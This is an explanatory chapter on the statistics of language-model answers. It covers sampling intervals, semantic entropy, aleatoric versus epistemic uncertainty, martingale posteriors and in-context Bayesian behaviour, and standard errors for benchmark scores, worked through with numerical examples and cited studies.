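Most users can't train another model, but they can ask a released one the same question as often as they like. With the weights, prompt and sampling settings fixed, every possible answer has a definite probability, and each new conversation gives an independent draw. The possible answers therefore form a population, and random numbers select the sample from it, as they did in the library poll. If 700 of 1,000 draws name Canberra as Australia's capital, the 95% interval for the share of this model's answers that do so is about 67% to 73%. Users can check the interval by drawing another 10,000 answers.

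The interval is no longer valid if the model changes. In *Knowing Your Uncertainty*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which updates to commercial models changed their output on the same task, so an interval estimated in March may not hold in April.

### From tokens to meanings

The probability $p(y \mid x)$ of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the answer "Canberra." has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, so its sequence probability is 0.40. "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra." has ten tokens, the first with probability 0.4 and the others with 0.97 each, so its sequence probability is about 0.30. Long answers tend to score low because they have more factors. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, describes a common remedy, the length-normalised score $p(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$,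 where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. It gives 0.63 for the short answer and 0.89 for the long one, which reverses their order. Such scores can be useful for ranking answers, but they aren't shares of the population, since these two add up to more than 1.

Both answers mean the same thing, so if the model has no other way of expressing it, 70% of its answers mean Canberra. Users usually want to know this total. A real model can word its answers in far too many ways to add up, and companies often don't reveal the probabilities, so researchers draw a sample of answers and group them by meaning.

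Suppose that of ten answers, seven mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. One simple measure is the share of the largest group, 70%. Another is the share of pairs that agree, which is 22 of 45, or 49%. This share is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two new answers would agree.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses all the groups. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure. The software draws several answers, and a second model judges, pair by pair, whether each answer implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into the same group. The last step is to compute the entropy of the group shares:

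$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if they all differed.

The grouping rule is part of the parameter's definition. Suppose two of the seven Canberra answers add that the city lies in the Australian Capital Territory. A strict rule that groups answers only when each implies the other could put these two in a group of their own, because the shorter answers don't imply them. The groups would then have 5, 2, 2 and 1 members, and the same ten answers would have an entropy of 1.22 nats.

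### How much ten answers reveal

The 0.80 is only an estimate of the entropy of all the answers the model could give. A standard approximation to its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i \hat p_i (\ln \hat p_i)^2 - \hat H^2\Big)} = \sqrt{\frac{1.137 - 0.643}{10}} \approx 0.22$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of group $i$ and $\hat H$ is the estimated entropy. The rough 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 1.24 nats. The share for Canberra is also very uncertain, with an interval from about 35% to 93%.

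The estimate is also too low on average, because ten draws tend to miss rare meanings. By the Good-Turing rule, the single Melbourne answer suggests that about 10% of the population has a meaning that the sample didn't include. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate species diversity from a small catch. One of their formulas, the Chao-Shen estimator, multiplies the observed shares by 0.9 and gives extra weight to groups that a sample could easily have missed. It gives an entropy of about 1.00 nats.

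McCabe and colleagues tested such corrections on five open models, using 100 answers per question as the reference. Uncorrected estimates from ten answers were too low on average. On biomedical questions, which can have several correct answers, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.4 nats, and the researchers' own version of the correction reduced it to 0.8–0.9 nats.

Ten identical answers are the most misleading case because the estimated entropy and its standard error are both zero, even though the model could still give other answers up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence.

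### Other wordings of the question

Zhang and colleagues argue that a prompt should be treated as a set of equivalent wordings rather than a single one, because changes that make no difference to a person can alter a model's answer. Each unit of this larger population is a wording paired with an answer, and whoever defines the population has to decide which wordings belong and how often each occurs. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys several methods that vary the prompt. One of them, SPUQ, paraphrases the prompt or adds dummy tokens to it and measures how much the answers change.

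Suppose that five randomly chosen wordings have Canberra shares of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The variance between wordings is 0.025, and the average variance within a wording, $p(1-p)$, is 0.19. With ten answers to each wording, the standard error of the overall share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.025}{5} + \frac{0.19}{50}} \approx 0.094$$

Fifty answers to the middle wording alone would give a standard error of 0.065, but the estimate would apply only to that wording. A million answers to each of the five wordings would still leave a standard error of 0.071, because the sample has only five wordings. Evert found the same effect when he counted pages instead of words.

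### Temperature and post-training

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the software draws from them. At temperature $T$, it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three cities are single tokens, the effect is easy to calculate:

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
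| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

The entropy of a model's answers approaches zero as the sampling temperature does, even though the model's weights and the correct answer, such as the capital of Australia, stay the same. A reported entropy is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature.

Post-training also narrows the spread, by changing the weights. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models a target distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one random draw per call. They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 1. For OLMo-2, an open model with published intermediate versions, the average distance was 0.24 after pretraining.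 It rose to 0.32 after training on demonstrations, then 0.41 after preferences and 0.44 after rewards. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the rise. In Qwen2.5, another open model, instruction training raised the distance from 0.20 to 0.54, while a version with trillions of extra pretraining tokens stayed at 0.17.

### Distributions that models state but don't sample

In the same experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Given the target of 70% A and 30% B, it chose A in all 200 calls. But when Jang and colleagues asked it to write out the whole distribution in one reply, the average distance from the target fell from about 0.5 to 0.03. That task is easier because the prompt states the target.

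Newer models also fail to sample well. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to guard four servers by inspecting one per call, each with equal probability. An attacker succeeds 75% of the time against a truly random guard, but one who targeted the least-inspected server would have succeeded 97% to 99.9% of the time against three Gemini models from the 3.0 to 3.5 series. In separate tests on Qwen3 models, no temperature up to 2 produced samples that passed a goodness-of-fit test. The models could, however, convert random numbers supplied to them into draws from a target distribution.

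Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trace the failure to the probabilities the model assigns. A small Qwen model was told that a coin would land heads 0.5% of the time, but it gave heads a probability of 0.678. An hour of specialised training partly reversed the failure. On kinds of distribution absent from the training set, it removed 36% of the excess error, while using the best temperature for each target removed only 19%. Their results also limit the earlier finding about description. The small model could usually name the right family and parameters, but the probabilities it listed were as inaccurate as its draws.

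The sampling is still valid because the 42s are proper draws from GPT-4o's distribution of answers, and anyone can calculate an interval for the 78%. But that interval gives no information about the distribution the model would write down if asked, which can be very different.

### Detecting wrong answers

Many researchers measure the spread of a model's answers, hoping that it is larger when the model is wrong. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

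*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On trivia questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, which is well above chance but may not be good enough for a system that has to keep errors rare. Many of one model's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of about zero, so no entropy threshold could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. For another model on biomedical questions, the error rate stayed well above a strict target even when thresholds were chosen to meet it. Adding a classifier that reads the model's internal activations generally helped, but training one requires answers already marked right or wrong.

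Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They called a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning. For four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low figures follow largely from the definition. These errors have almost no spread, so a right answer can only tie with them or look more uncertain.

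The frequency of such errors matters more. Across nine model sizes from 1 to 72 billion weights, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. This can make a detector look worse as models improve. For one Llama model on science questions, AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. If a third of the model's errors were self-consistent, the overall figure would be about 0.74, and if two-thirds were, it would be about 0.60. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on a benchmark covering several models, though a different mix of errors is only one possible explanation.

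Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model catches some repeated errors. A 70-billion-weight Llama model made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because their figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, and those questions had just three wrong options.

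### Chance, ignorance and ambiguity

Answers can vary because the outcome is random, because the model lacks knowledge, or because the question is unclear. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) stresses the importance of distinguishing chance (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2, which a small OpenAI model got wrong.

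The usual way to separate the two needs several models, or a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$:

$$\underbrace{H(\hat Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(\hat Y \mid \theta)}_{\text{average spread within a model}} + \underbrace{I(\hat Y; \theta)}_{\text{disagreement between models}}$$

Researchers commonly call the spread within each model aleatoric and the disagreement between models epistemic. If two models each answer Canberra half the time and Sydney half the time, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one model always answers Canberra and the other always answers Sydney, the total is the same, but all of it is epistemic. A single fixed model has no other model to disagree with, so its whole spread counts as aleatoric under this formula. That makes little sense here, because the capital of Australia isn't a matter of chance.

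The labels are also hard to apply to unclear questions. Dobriban gives the example of the request "Write a paragraph about an economist" and calls uncertainty about which economist is meant epistemic, because the system could ask. Liu and colleagues call ambiguity in a prompt aleatoric, because even a perfect model couldn't resolve it. Dobriban concludes that defining aleatoric uncertainty often comes down to "specifying what we choose not to predict". For example, uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature is mostly aleatoric for a model that sees only the prompt, but mostly epistemic for one that can look up a forecast. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what counts as knowledge.

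The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that some definitions of these terms contradict each other. For instance, Zhang and colleagues call the variance of the outcome epistemic and the variance of the fitted model aleatoric, which is roughly the reverse of common usage.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that measuring epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement term is incompatible with defining it as whatever more training data would remove, though both are standard. For example, a hidden fair coin might determine every label in region B, while all the training data comes from region A, where the labels have nothing to do with the coin. The disagreement term for a question about B then stays at $\ln 2$ however much data comes from A, but a single observation from B reduces it to zero. Young therefore distinguishes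 epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from the kind that needs a different source. For a model trained on web data, uncertainty about facts recorded only on pages behind a login would be the second kind.

Sale and colleagues, quoted in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), maintain that the distinction still holds and that its alleged failures are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Young's proof is compatible with this view, since defining "reducible" as reducible by some data from somewhere restores consistency. Anyone using that definition to decide what data to collect then has to specify which data they mean.

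Separating the sources of spread could also make error detection more accurate, because an ambiguous question can produce varied answers without any error, as *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out. A model asked for the capital of Georgia might answer Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half, and a detector based on total spread would wrongly flag both answers. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in classifiers that work through intermediate concepts, one estimate followed the model's errors and the other followed disagreement among human annotators. Evidence from image classifiers is less favourable. *Position* (2025) reports that aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and also at predicting annotator disagreement.

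Separating ambiguity from ignorance seems worthwhile when someone has the extra information it requires. When asking for the capital of Georgia, one could add "the country" or "the US state" to the prompt and see whether the spread disappears. One can't tell from ten answers to the original question whether they vary because "Georgia" is ambiguous or because the model hasn't learned the capitals.

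### The same spread in two different worlds

Alamri and colleagues add a term that depends on the truth, which they call external grounding. With squared-error scoring, a model's expected loss under its own distribution $q$, when the true distribution is $p$, splits into

$$\underbrace{1 - \sum_i q_i^2}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2}_{\text{grounding}}$$

For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the spread is 0.46. The grounding term is 0.14 if the capital is Canberra, but would be 1.14 if it were Sydney. More draws from the model would improve the estimate of the spread but would not show which grounding value applies. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) similarly describes semantic entropy as a function of the model's distribution alone.

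If a model answered "Sydney" all 1,000 times it was asked a question, we could be 95% confident that it gives a different answer less than 0.3% of the time at that temperature and with that wording. Estimating the probability that "Sydney" is correct requires checking how often equally consistent answers to other questions have been correct.

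## Bayesian prediction without a sampled population

A statistician can also assign a probability to "Sydney" without a record of past answers or a population. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as a price. Giving rain tomorrow a 30% chance means regarding 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. This probability measures the predictor's uncertainty about something people will later observe, and it doesn't require a population of days to sample from.

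De Finetti proved in the 1930s that a parameter follows from the predictions if they satisfy one condition, even though there is no set of units to average over.

### A parameter that nobody sampled

The condition is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence of observations doesn't depend on its order. For every length $n$ and every reordering $\sigma$,

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, z_{\sigma(n)})$$

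Suppose a predictor of coin tosses gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after seeing $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. It starts at 1/2, so heads, heads, tails has probability $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac14 = \frac1{12}$. The other two orders each come to $\frac12 \times \frac13 \times \frac24$, which is also $\frac1{12}$. In general, any sequence with $h$ heads in $n$ tosses has probability

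$$\frac{h!\,(n-h)!}{(n+1)!} = \int_0^1 \theta^h (1-\theta)^{n-h}\, d\theta$$

The right-hand side describes a different procedure, in which someone draws a number $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, and tosses it $n$ times. The prediction rule gives exactly the same probabilities as this procedure, even though the rule doesn't contain $\theta$ and nobody drew one.

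De Finetti's theorem generalises the example. If a predictor treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable, then there is a probability distribution $\pi$ such that

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^n p(z_i \mid \theta)\; \pi(d\theta)$$

For coin tosses, $\theta$ is the long-run share of heads, and the prior $\pi$ describes the predictor's uncertainty about that share before the first toss. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, note that de Finetti considered parameters "metaphysical" and wanted to make probability statements only about observable things. His theorem let him use a parameter as shorthand for predictions.

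The sequence has to be infinite. If a bag holds one red ball and one blue ball, the two orders of drawing them are equally likely, but the colours always differ. Independent draws with a chance $\theta$ of red would match in colour with probability $\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$, which is at least one half, so no mixture over $\theta$ can reproduce the distribution of draws from the bag.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, because in an exchangeable sequence of coin flips each head can raise the probability of the next. It is still wrong for running prose, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" should have different probabilities. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses a weaker condition, Markov exchangeability, which leads to a mixture of processes in which each item depends on the last few. Full exchangeability is more plausible for a list of examples in a prompt.

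### Simulating the missing data

Fong, Holmes and Walker argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations, since anyone with the complete population could simply compute the parameter. They therefore start from the predictor and fill in what is missing:

1. Draw the next observation from the predictor.
2. Add it to the data, update the predictor and draw again, until the population is complete or the quantity of interest has settled.
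3. Compute the quantity on the completed data.
4. Return to the original data and repeat many times.

The distribution of the results is the martingale posterior. For example, if a club has twelve members and seven of the ten who have answered a question said yes, the coin rule gives the eleventh a probability of 8/12 of saying yes. The twelfth then says yes with probability 9/13 if the eleventh did, and 8/13 otherwise.

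| Missing answers | Probability | Share of the club in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.46 | 75% |
| One yes, one no | 0.41 | 67% |
| Both no | 0.13 | 58% |

The probability that at least two-thirds of the club is in favour is therefore 87%. If the club had only ten members, there would be no uncertainty, as with the box of bolts. If the club admitted members forever, 95% of the completed shares would lie between about 0.39 and 0.89.

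A conventional Bayesian who began with a uniform prior on $\theta$ would report the same interval, by a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. Fong and colleagues illustrate the theorem with ten draws from a normal distribution whose true mean is 2. They simulated 1,000 further draws many times, and the means of the extended datasets closely matched the exact posterior, which is centred at 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The ten observed values stay fixed throughout, whereas a confidence interval depends on what other samples might have contained.

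A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one. In the club, the probability of a yes is 2/3 now. After the eleventh answer, it will be 9/13 if that answer is yes and 8/13 if it is no. The average, $\frac23 \times \frac9{13} + \frac13 \times \frac8{13}$, is 2/3. Simulated answers contain no new information, so they shouldn't shift the predictions on average. Every exchangeable predictor has this property, as do some others, and the property is enough to make the simulated shares converge.

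*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) calls the method "prior-free", which is true only in the sense that nobody writes down a prior for a parameter. The assumptions are in the prediction rule instead. For example, a rule that gave yes a probability of 0.7 whatever members had said would also be a martingale. In a club with infinitely many members, every completed share would then be 0.7, so the posterior would have no width.

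When a language model answers the same question in separate conversations, its answers are independent draws with fixed probabilities, so the posterior has no width. The posterior can have width only if the software includes each answer in the prompt for the next.

### Tests on language models

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Given fifty coin tosses, a model can give a probability for the fifty-first. Software can then sample that toss from this probability, append it to the prompt and repeat. This procedure can produce a martingale posterior if the model's predictions meet the required conditions.

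Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to show why it matters if a model's predictions depend on order. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to simulate the other 50 to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the prediction for a patient depends on whether the model simulates that patient first or last, the decision may also depend on that order, even though it is arbitrary.

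Their coin experiment compared Llama-2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an exact Bayesian predictor. Each model received 50 tosses, with a chance of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and continued the sequence for 25 or 100 more. Over 25 tosses, most of the models stayed within the predictor's 95% range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures from the range were more common over 100 tosses. When the data were 100 numbers from a bell curve and the models generated 50 more, every model in that comparison except GPT-3.5 departed clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed on patient records written out as text.

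An unusual prior is unlikely to explain the failures. In one of the coin tests, Falck and colleagues replaced the even prior with one under which the expected number of heads in twelve tosses is one, and the reference range moved by only about 0.0001. Long runs can also fail because the model stops doing the task. If this happens with probability 1% at each toss, it will affect 22% of runs of 25 tosses and 63% of runs of 100, so failures on short runs are more informative.

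Later studies disagree about what goes wrong. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and attributed the deviations mainly to poor priors. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, fed 100 tosses one at a time to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights and compared each prediction with $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, while those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

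A poor prior could explain why the small models' predictions are too moderate, but it less easily explains why the large models' predictions are too extreme. Under the standard family of priors for coins, the prediction lies between the prior mean and the observed share of heads, so no single prior in that family can produce both a prediction below 0.25 for a coin that shows 25% heads and one above 0.75 for a coin that shows 75%.

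*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the martingale property on question answering, a more common use of language models than predicting coin tosses. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one conversation. In the paper's main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, violating the martingale property, and then stabilised. Starting the list of answers with five from separate conversations removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for a martingale.

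The stable probabilities weren't necessarily better. Without the starting answers, Llama got 50% of a set of common-sense questions right, compared with 78% when it answered directly. With five starting answers, its accuracy was again 78%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled. On another set of questions, the same method roughly halved the gap.

The martingale property also applies to a chain of reasoning, because nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the starting opinion alone. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model rate the confidence that a model's text expressed before and after reasoning. They then fitted

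$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{constant} + \text{error}$$

If $M = 0.2$ and the constant is $-0.1$, an initial confidence of 0.8 rises to 0.86 on average, and one of 0.2 falls to 0.14. Positive values of $M$ were widespread on forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, and forecasts tended to be less accurate when $M$ was higher. The confidence ratings are rough, but random error in the first rating would lower $M$, so it can't explain the positive values.

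### The case that models are close enough

The opposing argument starts from the training objective. Suppose the pretraining text consisted of tosses from many coins, with their chances of heads spread evenly from 0 to 1. Among sequences that begin with seven heads in ten tosses, the next toss would be heads two-thirds of the time, which is also the Bayesian answer. Next-token training favours a model that matches this frequency. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the general result for unlimited data and model capacity. In real documents, topics and formats take the place of coins, and *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a model implicitly infers such a hidden concept from the prompt.

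In this account the prior is the frequency of each kind of task in the training data, so the account still relies on a population, whose units are tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the learned procedure as useful only relative to a population of tasks. When researchers control that population, a model can come very close to Bayesian prediction. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer (the standard network design for language models) trained on artificial tasks almost matched the exact Bayesian predictor after three or four examples. However, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work that found departures from Bayesian prediction on tasks outside the training families, and warns that a good average loss doesn't show that a model is Bayesian.

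Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact tests. They propose to measure how much the failures cost. If $b_t$ is the Bayesian prediction and $q_t$ the model's, the extra loss over a sequence that follows the Bayesian predictor's own probabilities is, on average,

$$\sum_t E\big[ D(b_t \,\|\, q_t) \big]$$

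where $D$ is the divergence from the analysis of next-token training. After 256 coin tosses, the cost per toss was 0.020 bits for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so this is a small loss. Order effects were also modest on a standard knowledge test. Shuffling the worked examples in the prompt moved the probability of the right answer by a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

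Chlon and colleagues also considered whether the models simply repeat observed frequencies. After four tosses, a frequency rule often gives an unseen outcome a probability of zero. The 7-billion-weight model was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to that rule by 0.13 bits. By 256 tosses, the two predictions are nearly the same, so the comparison can no longer distinguish them.

This is good evidence that the models predict the next toss almost as well as a Bayesian would, but weaker evidence that they can be used to measure uncertainty. The 7-billion-weight model's probability of heads differed from the Bayesian one by about 4 percentage points on average. After 256 tosses, the Bayesian posterior for the coin's long-run share of heads has a standard deviation of at most 3 percentage points. An error of 4 points makes predictions only slightly worse, but it is larger than the posterior's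 standard deviation.

### Choosing the posterior first

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, published in July, doesn't require the language model to be Bayesian. The statistician first writes down a reference probability model for the states that matter, such as "urgent" and "routine", and for the evidence $y$. The estimand is that model's posterior,

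$$\pi^*(y) = P(\text{state} \mid y)$$

Suppose 20% of patients are urgent, and fever occurs in 60% of urgent cases and 15% of the others. For a patient with a fever, the posterior probability of "urgent" is $0.12/(0.12 + 0.12)$, or 50%. This number doesn't depend on any language model or on the wording of a prompt.

The language model's probabilities then serve as an indirect measurement of the posterior, much as the height of mercury in a tube measures temperature. In one of Dixon's examples, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, but gives them 0.20 and 0.40 when the same evidence is laid out differently. Grouping the phrases by meaning and adding their probabilities gives 0.60 for "urgent" in both layouts. A calibration rule, fitted to cases with known posteriors, must still convert this 0.60 into an estimate of $\pi^*$.

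Dixon tested the method on two small OpenAI models with 520 artificial scenarios whose posteriors could be computed exactly. On 100 scenarios held out from all fitting, the average error was about 0.04, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between distributions. The method's 90% uncertainty sets, which assume the scenarios are exchangeable, contained the true posterior in 94% of cases for one model and 90% for the other. Calibration raised the correlation between the entropy of the phrase probabilities and the entropy of the true posterior from essentially zero to 0.74.

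Variation between five repeats of a measurement made up less than 2% of the squared error, so asking again would have helped very little. The order of the material still mattered, as it did in the in-context tests. When the wording was paraphrased, the estimate stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of cases for the two models, but this fell to 71% and 81% when the evidence was moved ahead of the definitions.

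The proposal makes it unusually clear what a model's probability estimates. Its weakness is that it needs a reference posterior. If fever occurs in 40% of non-urgent cases, a perfectly calibrated system will reproduce the wrong 50%. On real market commentary, where no exact posterior was available, Dixon compared the model's answers with manually checked labels instead. The calibration also holds only for scenarios like those in the sample, so the method needs a population of cases, though not of text.

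### Coherent and wrong

Suppose a model trained on the invented web, where 60 copied pages name Sydney as Australia's capital, always answers "Sydney". Its answers are exchangeable, and simulated answers never shift its probabilities, so its martingale posterior puts all the probability on Sydney. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises a model's probabilities whether or not those probabilities are factually correct.

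Bayesians can reply that coherence was only meant as a minimum requirement. Someone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money for certain, but avoiding this doesn't guarantee good forecasts. That is a fair defence of the theory, though it doesn't help a user decide whether to believe the model's answer.

A stronger reply is that data eventually overwhelm the prior. After 35 heads in 50 tosses, an even prior gives a probability of 0.69 for heads on the next toss, while the prior that expects one head in twelve gives 0.58. After 3,500 heads in 5,000 tosses, both give 0.70. But the data must be relevant to the question, and a prompt that asks for the capital of Australia contains none. The answer then depends entirely on the model's training, in which each copy of a page may have counted as further evidence.

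More data may not help if the predictor is unsuitable. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) shows that the martingale posterior can settle on the wrong value when simulated data differ systematically from real data in the quantity of interest. Even when it settles on the right value, its width can be wrong. In one regression example, the 95% sets contained the true value only 78.5% of the time. The paper's remedy starts each simulation from a bootstrap resample of the observed data, which makes the sets wide enough without extra simulation. This corrects the width but does not stop the posterior from settling on the wrong value.

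Another defence is that every statistical method makes assumptions and that Bayesians state theirs. This works for Dixon's reference model, which anyone can read and dispute, but it works badly for a web-trained model. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats the pretraining distribution as the prior over tasks. On this view, the Olmo developers changed the prior when they included each code file about three times on average. They did so to raise test scores, not because anyone had judged tasks involving code to be three times as probable.

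De Finetti's emphasis on observable events suggests a better reply, which is to score a long series of predictions against what happens. This requires someone to choose which questions to include.

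## Accuracy and calibration over a population of questions

A record of past answers is informative only about questions like the ones in the record. A question population is the set of prompts over which someone averages a model's results, with a weight for each prompt. It could be everything that doctors ask a chatbot in a year, or every possible problem in school algebra. Let $x_q$ be the probability that the model answers question $q$ correctly, and let $w_q$ be the question's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The mean accuracy is

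$$\mu = \sum_q w_q\, x_q$$

This parameter describes how the model performs in use, regardless of the text it was trained on. Someone has to decide which answers are correct and which questions belong to the population.

### The standard error of a benchmark score

Developers usually estimate accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the formula from the library poll gives a standard error of 4 percentage points and a 95% interval of 72% to 88%.

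Chance enters twice, once in the choice of questions and once in the sampling of answers. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

In one of Miller's examples, $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $E[x(1-x)]$ is 1/6. For 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points with one answer per question and 2.9 points with unlimited answers. If we care only about those 100 questions, the $\text{Var}(x)$ term disappears, and the standard error is 4.1 points with one answer per question and zero with unlimited answers.

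Lowering the temperature to zero removes the randomness in the answers. On true-or-false questions, this turns each $x$ into 0 or 1, which raises $\text{Var}(x)$ from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error with one answer per question is still 5 points, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all its questions wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them:

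$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on question $i$ and $\bar s$ is the average. For Anthropic models on DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the simple formula. The 9,622 questions were therefore worth about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88, and on the reading test RACE-H it was only 1.10.

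*GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for the clustered formula, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits a model with one correlation shared by all clusters. This model extends easily to many language models, but it is only an approximation when some passages have much more repetitive questions than others.

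The usual 95% intervals also miss the true accuracy too often on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies and found that these intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior is almost the same. For small benchmarks with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups reached the right coverage in their simulations.

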